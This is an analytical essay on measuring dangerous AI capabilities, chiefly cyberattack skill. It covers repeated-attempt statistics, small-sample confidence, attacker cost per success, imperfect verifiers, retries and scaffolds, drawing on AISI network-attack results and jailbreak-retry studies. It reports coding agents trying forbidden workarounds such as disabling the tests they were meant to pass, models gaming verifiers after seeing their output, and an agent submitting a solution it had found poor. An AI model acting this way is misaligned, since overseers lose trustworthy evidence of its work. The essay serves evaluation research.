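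On any single task, the chance of continued failure shrinks very quickly with repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow growth across tasks to differences in their difficulty. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most tasks on which its success rate is well above 1/k, and few of those on which it is well below. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many tasks have tiny success rates.

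Suppose tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 50%, and the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so a tenth remain unsolved after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. If every task had a 50% success rate instead, only about 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. For large k, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. The smaller b is, the more tasks have success rates near zero and the more slowly the unsolved share shrinks.

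Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against recorded attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 prompts meant to get past models' refusals. Failures fell rapidly on each individual problem or prompt, as expected, and the slow growth in success appeared only in the average. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had not shown this slow growth in earlier work. They found that every prompt got past its refusals within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average.

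*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzed the attempts that Brown and colleagues recorded on the software issues and estimated an exponent of 0.12, which means that ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by only about a quarter. The paper puts the first-attempt success rate at 14.4%, slightly lower than the original figure. With that starting rate, the exponent implies that 250 attempts should solve about 56% of the issues, which matches what Brown and colleagues observed.

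For a capability threshold, retries therefore matter most on tasks that a model can occasionally do, and they can't give it an ability it lacks. Brown and colleagues also gave the Pythia models, an older family with less training on code, 10,000 attempts at each of the competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any of them.

### Predicting thousands of attempts from dozens

Users may send a popular model the same kind of request far more often than evaluators can feasibly test it. Kazdan and colleagues looked for ways to use the results of roughly one to 100 attempts per problem to predict success over as many as 1,000.

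The most common method is to plot success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extend the line. Kazdan and colleagues note that the points on such a line aren't independent measurements, because they all come from the same runs. They add that growth over the first few attempts may follow a different pattern from growth over thousands. In their tests, this method often predicted success rates above 100%. An alternative, extended from Schaeffer and colleagues' work, first estimated the spread of difficulty but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts.

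Their own method also starts from how difficulty varies across problems. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. They use most of their attempts on problems the model has rarely or never solved, because the result after a thousand tries depends heavily on whether a hard problem has a success rate of 1% or 0.01%, but not on whether an easy one has a rate of 25% or 75%.

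To test this, they used existing collections of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and resistance to harmful prompts. They hid most of the attempts, made predictions from the rest and compared the predictions with the full record. Their method came closest to the true figures across the models and datasets they tried.

Basing a threshold decision on such a prediction alone would be risky. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check success rates below one in 10,000, and they note that developers may care about numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. A beta distribution also can't represent a group of tasks with exactly zero chance of success, so it always predicts that success will approach 100% with enough attempts. It would eventually overestimate success in the example above, where half the tasks are impossible. Fitting the distribution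 also requires a reasonable number of tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, relies on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

### What ten runs can establish

Many of the most realistic tests are so long and expensive that evaluators run them only about ten times. Three successes in ten suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson), runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such ten-run tests. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer successes would be equally rare.

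This uncertainty also affects estimates of success over repeated attempts. A model with a 7% success rate has about a 29% chance of at least one success in five attempts, while a model with a 65% rate has more than a 99% chance. The gap between the estimates of 0.83 and 0.92 is small compared with that range. Choosing the right estimator is worthwhile, but evaluators would learn far more from another twenty runs.

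Ten failures are still harder to interpret, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% by the one-sided limit given earlier, or 31% by the two-sided interval used here for three successes. A model with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts. An evaluator who ruled out the capability after ten failures could therefore be wrong even if an attacker also had only ten attempts.

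To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, a developer needs about 28 failed test runs, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker can make. That means about 285 runs for an attacker with ten attempts and over 2,800 for one with a hundred. Running that many tests is hard when each run costs tens or hundreds of dollars and takes many hours, so a developer will usually need other evidence to rule a capability out, such as the model's failure on easier tasks that the attack depends on.

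The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, shows how much can depend on a few runs. Mythos Preview's three completions in April 2026 were the first by any model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 as two of ten. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, added a result for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights.

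| Model on The Last Ones | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a gap as large as three against six, in either direction, would occur more than a third of the time by a standard exact test. The counts on this simulation are weak evidence that the newer version is better. AISI had stronger evidence from the industrial simulation, which the newer version completed and the earlier one did not. By July the best models had reached seven completions in ten attempts. If Kimi K3, with one completion, were as good as those models, a gap this large would occur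 about 2% of the time by the same test.

The average number of steps completed shows partial progress, which the success counts leave out. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps overall, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single completion that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. AISI had drawn nearly the same conclusion from Mythos Preview's three completions. The evaluators evidently treated one success in ten attempts as enough to show that a model can do this at all. They used the number of completions to describe how reliably a model does it.

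The newest results come from tests AISI published in December 2026 on Zero Energy, a better-defended simulation with no deliberately planted route for the attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate at about 74%. AISI said that the simulation "was solved the first time we used it", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so counting only first attempts would lead to the same conclusion as counting all of them.

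Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that no human defenders were watching the network. A hundred more successes under those conditions would not show how the models would perform without the router error.

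### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some uses of a model need more than one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. This falls as k grows, while pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, rises.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
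| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 77% |

A model with a 30% success rate looks highly capable in the middle column and almost useless in the last column. Even a model with an 80% success rate will probably fail at least once in five attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within an attack, where each must succeed before the next can begin. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to complete it 60% of the time. The steps aren't equally hard, and models tend to get stuck at particular points. Still, the calculation shows how a modest improvement in reliability at each step could double the number of completed attacks.

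Time horizons, a measure METR developed, also take reliability into account. OpenAI describes a time horizon as the length of task that a system can complete with a specified reliability, with length often measured by how long a human would take. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. The 80% horizon is shorter because models generally do worse on longer tasks. Someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success may care more about the 50% horizon, while someone who needs the model to work the first time would look at the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

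If a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of a certain length, three independent attempts give it an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, which is above the 80% standard. But a 50% horizon describes an average over tasks. If the model always completes half the tasks of that length and never completes the others, it still completes only half of them when given three attempts at each.

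AISI calculates similar horizons for hacking tasks and focuses on 80% reliability. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI could not estimate Mythos Preview's horizon nearly as precisely, because even under the same limit the model completed the six longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, on every attempt. With no task hard enough to make the model fail regularly, AISI could not tell how quickly the model's reliability would drop on longer tasks.

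The choice between 50% and 80% reliability may matter less for tracking progress than for judging a single model. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every eight months at both levels. By May 2026, it estimated that METR's 80% horizon on software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. Models would still reach a threshold set at a given horizon earlier at 50% reliability than at 80%, but at these growth rates the delay could be only months.

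### What a success costs

For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of attempts matters mainly because each one costs something. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed once. Call this average E. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they must start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The expected cost per success is therefore the cost of an attempt divided by p.

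At $100 per attempt and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $333 on average. If the 30% comes from only ten runs, the confidence interval for that average is about $150 to $1,500. An attacker can't count on paying the average, and at a 30% success rate would have to budget for nine attempts, or $900, to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

A cheap model that often fails can cost less per success than an expensive one that usually works. Brown and colleagues compared five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with one attempt each by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two stronger models of the time. DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, or about 12 cents per solved issue. Claude solved 26.7% for $51 (about 64 cents each), and GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 (about 54 cents each).

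Prices now differ even more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that one full-length run on its network simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. As a hypothetical example, if DeepSeek V4-Pro completed an attack in only 1% of runs, each success would cost $119 on average, less than half the cost per success of a model at $85 per run that succeeded 30% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's true chance of completing the attack in The Last Ones may be far below 1%, since it did worse there than Sonnet 4.5. But even a 1% success rate could matter for a model this cheap, and a ten-run test would usually miss it.

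The formula assumes that failed attempts have no consequences beyond the computing bill and that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. It also applies to only one task at a time. For example, at $10 per attempt, two tasks with success rates of 50% and 10% cost $20 and $100 per success, an average of $60, but dividing $10 by the average success rate of 30% gives only $33.

The median cost of a run can understate what an attacker would pay per success. On Zero Energy, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its cost per success equals its average cost per run, which a few long runs could push above the median. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but an attacker would also have paid for any runs that stopped early. The better estimate for that model is therefore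 the total spent on all runs divided by the number of successes.

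## Checking work: choosing among attempts and prompting the model to try again

Calculating a cost per success assumes that the attacker can tell which attempts worked. In a test, an answer key or scoring program does this, so a model that solves a task once in twenty attempts gets credit for the one good answer. A user rarely has an answer key, so they usually have to find the good answer some other way.

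### Choosing with an imperfect verifier

Suppose a user checks a model's fresh attempts in order and uses the first one that a verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The verifier then accepts any given attempt with probability

a = ps + (1 − p)f

For the third attempt to be the first one accepted and also correct, the verifier must reject two attempts, each with probability 1 − a, and then accept a correct one, with probability ps. Adding up the same calculation for every attempt from the first to the kth gives the chance that the user ends up with a correct answer:

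(ps/a)(1 − (1 − a)^k)

If a model is right 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones, then ps is 0.09 and a is 0.135, so two-thirds of accepted attempts are correct. Within twenty attempts, the verifier accepts one about 94.5% of the time, and the user has a correct answer 63% of the time. A perfect verifier would raise that 63% to 88%, the ordinary pass@20.

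More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. The user's chance of getting a correct answer therefore can't exceed two-thirds, however many attempts the model makes.

The ceiling is easier to see as odds. Among accepted attempts, the odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f. This verifier multiplies the odds by 18, turning 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. If successes are much rarer, most of the answers it accepts will still be wrong.

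| Chance of success per attempt | Twenty attempts, perfect verifier | Twenty attempts, this verifier | Unlimited attempts, this verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 63% | 67% |
| 1% | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The last row matters most for claims about very large numbers of attempts. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, but a user with this verifier would almost always stop at a wrong answer first.

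False rejections do less damage than false acceptances, because a rejected answer only requires another attempt. A stricter verifier that accepts half of the correct attempts and 1% of the incorrect ones gives the 10% model a 60% chance of success within twenty attempts, slightly lower than with the more lenient verifier. Within fifty attempts, the chance rises to 81% with the stricter verifier but levels off at 67% with the lenient one.

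The other extreme is a novice who accepts good and bad protocols equally often, so s equals f. The novice's choice then leaves the odds unchanged, and their chance of a correct answer can't exceed the model's first-attempt rate, however many protocols the model writes. A novice who can test a protocol and go back for another if it fails has a better way to verify, though testing is often slow.

The formula treats the verifier's mistakes as independent across attempts. In practice, the verifier may be unable to catch the mistake the model makes most often on a particular task. The false-acceptance rate on that task is then much higher than the average, and the ceiling is lower.

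*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first posted as *Inference Scaling FLaws* (2024), argued that unit tests and language-model judges accept some wrong solutions, and that more attempts can't reduce the rate at which they do so. At the time, researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by rewriting code until it passed its tests. A later version of the paper also reports a strong correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its false-positive rate, so a verifier's error rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

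A weak verifier can also worsen results when it guides a search while the model is still working. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested this on two small models from the Mistral and DeepSeekMath families. With few samples, using a verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue beat plain repeated sampling. As the number of samples grew, the advantage shrank and then reversed, because the search discarded some good partial solutions that the verifier had ranked too low.

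Majority voting needs no verifier because it chooses the answer that the model gives most often. This works well if the model is usually right. If the model is right only one time in ten, voting will select a wrong answer unless the wrong answers are so varied that none comes up as often as the right one. Voting is therefore a poor way to recover the occasional successes that pass@k counts.

### How much a model can recover by judging itself

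An agent can check its own work, and a test with an answer key can show how much performance it loses by doing so. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write checks for simulated customer-service work and for tasks in everyday apps. The model read the policies and tool descriptions but not the answers. The checks were prompts to the same model, which also read the state of the simulated database after each attempt.

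If an attempt failed the checks, the software summarized the reasons in an instruction and the model tried once more. The software then kept the first attempt unless the checks clearly favored the second. For the runs below, Asgari and colleagues had also used ten labeled examples per setting to test whether adjusting the checks would improve them. Only the retail checks changed as a result.

| Setting | First attempt correct | Chosen attempt correct | Either attempt correct | Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected |
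|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.5% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 39% | 26% |
| Retail | 83.2% | 84.2% | 88.5% | 53% | 25% |
| Telecom | 75.0% | 79.6% | 84.2% | 13% | 23% |
| Everyday apps | 89.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 29% | 23% |

An evaluator with an answer key who counted a success on either attempt would report the fourth column, while a user relying on the agent to choose between attempts would get the third. The agent's choices captured half of the 9.2 points available from perfect selection in telecom and about a fifth of the 5.3 points available in retail. The checks accepted the fewest wrong attempts in telecom and the most in retail, as we would expect from the formula, but four settings are too few to establish a pattern.

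A perfect verifier would probably add more than these gaps suggest. When the checks accepted a wrong first attempt, the agent stopped, so nobody knows whether a second attempt would have succeeded.

In a separate comparison on smaller sets of tasks, removing the second attempt lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by 7.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 12.1. The loss was 14.9 points on customer service and much smaller on the app tasks, where the agent already sees many of its errors when it runs code. No other component's removal lowered the success rate in all five repeats.

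Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had much more trouble recognizing its own correct attempts in telecom. Always choosing the better attempt would have raised its score by 18.4 points, but its checks rated wrong attempts about as highly as correct ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because this was a single run, but the model clearly produced correct work that it couldn't pick out.

### Prompts that tell the model more

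An evaluator can also send the model a message and let it continue working. These messages range from "continue", which contains no information about the answer, to hints that contain part of the answer.

Telling a model to "continue" mainly helps if it stops too early. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models an hour to play a series of puzzle games by clicking and dragging on a screen. Three of the smaller OpenAI models gave up in 56% to 69% of their sessions. The paper didn't test whether asking them to continue would have helped, but it would at least have let them use their remaining time. To avoid hinting at whether an answer is right, the evaluator has to send the message after every answer. If it follows only wrong answers, a model could learn that it means the answer was wrong.

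#### Check your work

A neutral request to check an answer can fix mistakes, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Let x be the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and y the share of correct answers that it spoils. If its accuracy was p before the check, its accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − y) + (1 − p)x

Checking therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − p)x is greater than py. Suppose the model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its correct ones. A model that starts at 80% accuracy drops to 76%, while one that starts at 20% rises to 34%. First-attempt accuracy is often low on the hard tasks used as proxies for dangerous capabilities, so a model has fewer correct answers to spoil by checking.

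This calculation scores only the final answer. If the evaluator instead counts a task as solved when either the original or the revised answer is correct, revision cannot lower the score, even when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The evaluator is then using the answer key to choose between the two answers, and a user without the key may not be able to pick the correct one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable external feedback and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it possible. Both papers are too old to show how well current models check their own work, especially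 since developers may have trained newer models to do it.

A recent experiment on this question came close to a null result, but this is of little help because the models rarely succeeded. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started three GPT-5.6 models from 12 saved points at which an agent had failed a command-line task. From each point, a model could retry, verify the current result or hand over to a replacement agent, with eight runs of each option. When they picked the best option from some runs and scored it on others, it succeeded between 1.4% and 8.3% of the time.

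In 487 of the 864 runs, however, the model didn't follow the required recovery procedure, and only 364 runs produced a score from the task's own verifier. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether checking works better than retrying. For the weakest model, separate samples had the same best option 85% of the time when each option had one run per sample, but only because every option had failed in both samples. An evaluator who looked only at this agreement might have reported a stable finding that checking makes no difference.

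#### An error message

An error message comes from the task environment, so a real user's agent would usually see it too. It shows that something went wrong, but it can mislead the model about what. For example, a request may time out after the server has carried it out.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated such faults for an agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that retried after any error succeeded in 64% of 25 runs and repeated an action unnecessarily in 72%. When software first checked whether the action had already taken effect, success rose to 100% and unnecessary repetition fell to 20%.

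Mansoor and colleagues then tested checking and retrying separately and together, at a medium fault rate. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, checking and then retrying if necessary about 72%, and checking without retrying about 80%. They regard the last two results as comparable and credit most of the gain to the check. That check was a program written for the task, with direct access to the simulated records, so the result doesn't show that asking a model to check its own work would help as much.

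#### You are wrong

The value of telling a model that its answer is wrong depends partly on how many answers are possible. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing will find the right one within four tries if it never repeats a rejected option. On an open-ended task, the same feedback rules out only one of a practically unlimited number of answers.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of details about the failure. They gave OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini six fresh attempts at each of 75 real bugs in Python software, which produced 181 failures. For each failure, they restored the original files and ran five retries. The plain retry used exactly the original prompt, and the other four added information about the failed attempt.

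| Information added to the retry | Failures fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 29.8% |
| Digest of test results | 35.4% |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% |
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% |

All four kinds of information did better than a plain retry, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The confidence intervals ran from slight harm to a gain of about 19 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. Retries with the transcript did 18.6 points better than plain ones on the first 46 bugs, a difference that passed the significance test, but 5.9 points worse on the other 29.

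A follow-up added retries with only a notice that the previous attempt had failed. The notice made no significant difference. The smaller model fixed 31% of failures with it and 28% without it, while the larger gpt-5.4 fixed 41% with it and 48% without it. With the transcript, the smaller model fixed 43% and gpt-5.4 fixed 58%. The transcript's advantage over the notice was significant only for the smaller model, whose run stopped after 156 of the 181 failures.

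A similar statement had a large effect on the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues restored 24 positions in a game called Bolt Unscrew that no further moves could solve, though the game didn't indicate this. Without help, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered by restarting or undoing moves in 8 of 24 runs. In most of the others, it assumed that a click had missed and tried again. When the researchers told it that the board required recovery, it recovered in 23 of 24 runs, and naming the restart button as well made no difference.

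This is probably because the coding agent already had most of the information the notice could provide. Its prompt included the bug's failing tests, and it could rerun them after each change. The puzzle player had no such signal and had to infer that the position was lost.

Recovering from a dead end did not lead the model to solve the puzzle. None of the 153 runs that Zhang and colleagues continued from dead ends finished the level. Of the 45 that recovered after being told about the board, 34 went on to create another dead end. In a further test, none of 126 retries finished the level, whether the model had the full history of the failed attempt, its own summary of it, or nothing. In its summaries, the model attributed the failures to missed clicks or missing observations and never identified the real cause, which was that it had used up its free holes.

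#### A hint

Hints give the model information about the solution, such as a rule, the location of a bug or the next step. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules of each game, which it would otherwise have had to work out by playing. It could then state 88% of the rules correctly, up from 43%, but it completed only 60% of the levels, up from 50%. With the rules supplied, most of the remaining difficulty lay in planning.

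The evaluator supplies part of the ability when a message contains information that the model couldn't have found in its environment and that the user in the threat model couldn't have given it. "Continue" and a neutral request to check don't supply any, because anyone can send them, and neither does a genuine error message. "You are wrong" does if the verdict comes from an answer key that the user wouldn't have, but on a login page it only repeats what the page would show. For the lost puzzle boards, recognizing the dead end was part of the skill under test, so the runs in which the model was told about it measure only what the model could do after someone else had recognized it.

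By the same standard, an expert's hint can belong in a test of how much a model helps experts, but not in a test of what it can do alone or with a novice. Evaluators can avoid some arguments about which messages should count by reporting the score after each kind of message separately.

Feedback may also help a model satisfy the verifier without doing the whole task. Ye and colleagues ran the successful bug fixes through each project's full set of tests. Among successful plain retries, 3 of 54 failed another test that the official fix passes, compared with 11 of 71 when the model had seen the transcript and 16 of 72 when it had seen both the lesson and the digest. When only fixes that passed all of these tests were counted, the transcript's advantage over a plain retry fell from 9.4 points to 5.0. The counts are small, and Ye and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results.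 Still, it suggests that an evaluator can't assume a verifier's false-acceptance rate stays the same once the model has seen the verifier's output.

### Retrying individual steps

Most of these examples allow another attempt at a whole task, but an agent can also retry a single step and continue from there, which can have a much larger effect. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network does, and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.9. The chance of completing all of them is 0.9^32, or about 3%.

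If the model can retry each step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time if the tries are independent. The chance of completing the task becomes 0.99^32, or about 72%. Without these retries, a model would need about 37 fresh attempts at the whole task for the same chance of at least one success. With them, a completed run takes about three extra tries at single steps, because the model keeps its progress when it retries.

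A first attempt can already include such retries, so a model that scores 72% before being prompted to try again may almost never complete the task if it has to get every step right the first time.

The calculation assumes that a second try at a step is as likely to work as the first. Ye and colleagues' plain retries show that this can be far from true for whole tasks. The smaller model fixed 60% of the bugs on its first attempts, but only 30% of the remaining bugs when it retried them with the same prompt. The rate fell because the remaining bugs were, on average, harder for the model.

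Their five retries per failure show the same clustering. If a given kind of retry had been equally likely to fix every failure, and the retries had been independent, about 19 of the 181 failures would have been fixed by none of the five and about one by all five. The actual numbers were 63 and 17. If a second try at a failed step were similarly half as likely to succeed as a first try, one retry per step would raise the chance of completing the 32 steps from 3% to about 16%, far short of 72%.

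The model must also notice that a step has failed. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered without help from roughly a third of dead ends. If a model noticed only that share of its failures, but its second tries were as good as its first, its chance of completing the task would be about 10%. With weaker second tries, the chance would be about 6%.

| Assumption about retries at each of 32 steps | Chance of completing the task |
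|---|---|
| No retries | 3% |
| One retry, half as likely to succeed, one in three failures noticed | 6% |
| One retry, as likely to succeed, one in three failures noticed | 10% |
| One retry, half as likely to succeed, every failure noticed | 16% |
| One retry, as likely to succeed, every failure noticed | 72% |

Retrying the current step is also useless if the mistake happened earlier. In the puzzles, a move could make a level unsolvable several moves before anything visibly went wrong, so the player had to undo the earlier move or restart. In an attack, a failed step may alert a defender and make the next try harder. Mistaking a success for a failure can also do damage, as when Mansoor and colleagues' agent repeated an action that had already worked.

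Even a model with ample evidence of a failure may not change course. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles such as read-only files in the way of coding agents built on eight models. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence to see this in 98.6% of runs, usually within the first ten or so of their 80 allowed steps. But in 34.0% of the runs they kept going until the steps ran out. Giving them a tool for asking a human for help cut that share to 6.7%. After gathering the evidence, some agents also tried forbidden ways around the obstacle, including disabling the tests they were supposed to pass. If an agent succeeded in disabling the tests, a passing result would no longer be evidence that it had fixed anything.

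## How scaffolds and budgets change the measured result

Giving coding agents a tool for asking a human for help, a change to the scaffold and not to the models, changed how the agents behaved. Other changes to a scaffold or budget can also alter a measured result, even if the model and the number of attempts stay the same.

### What each part of a scaffold does

A language model only produces text, so a control loop has to act on that text. The loop sends the model the task, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the outcome to a record of the run, and sends the record back so the model can choose its next action. Without a loop, the model would have to write a complete solution without seeing whether any of it worked.

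Some loops are also designed to filter out poor actions before carrying them out. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Triframe, one of the two scaffolds METR mostly uses. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals, after which the software carries out only the highest-rated one. METR's other main scaffold, ReAct, takes one action after another.

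Tools let the model run commands, edit files or browse the web. They remove failures in which the model can identify the right action but can't carry it out, though badly built tools cause new failures. When METR tested a ready-made version of ReAct in 2024, the agent performed very poorly until METR replaced its command tools with ones that shortened long outputs and stopped commands that ran too long.

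The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold also needs a memory, which at its simplest is the whole record of the run. A long record eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that this could limit what agents gained from extra steps, especially when the scaffold had no way to shorten the record.

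Compaction replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary so that a long run can continue. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026), the model wrote a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, when the scaffold used compaction, and concludes that testing without it would underestimate certain models. Compaction doesn't prevent every memory failure, because a summary can omit something the model needs later.

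A token budget allows less work than its size suggests, because the scaffold resends the record at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. By the 130th step, the record is 130,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 8.5 million tokens in total. A 10-million-token limit would stop this run soon after its first compaction. Evaluators who count only newly processed tokens will report much smaller budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 million total tokens for one session with the model Kimi K2.7, but only about 3 million that the system hadn't already processed and stored.

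Stopping rules commonly end a run when the model submits a correct answer, reaches a limit on tokens, steps or time, or shows signs of repeating itself. Wei and colleagues saw agents issue the same command over and over, and extra steps did little to fix this. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged at least three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. This saves money but could end a run just before the model tries a different approach.

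Raising the token limit alone can help only runs that reach it, so an evaluator can check why runs ended to see whether a larger budget might have helped. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, 39% of the unsolved runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, only 1% of the unsolved runs did, and the rest ended because the model kept giving much the same answer.

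### How much a better scaffold adds

The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of software flaws from 5% to 71%, but METR has found much smaller effects on broader sets of tasks. In March 2024, METR published a study of 195 tasks in areas including programming, system administration and question answering. It ran the study to help estimate how large a safety margin evaluators need for later improvements. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools solved 30%.

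METR then improved the scaffold by adding tools, adjusting the prompts and having the model generate eight possible actions at each step, from which a second model trained on human ratings chose the best. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that scaffolding can't easily greatly improve a model that its developer has already trained well for this kind of work. However, METR had tried only some of the available techniques, and the tasks didn't focus on dangerous capabilities.

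Some readers doubted METR's results because it didn't use commercial coding agents, which developers had put far more work into by 2026. METR therefore compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. It estimated a time horizon with each scaffold and repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, and METR found neither difference significant.

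The transcripts suggest why products that work well for programmers might not do better here. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Human users often check in on these agents and can correct such mistakes, but no one does this in METR's tests.

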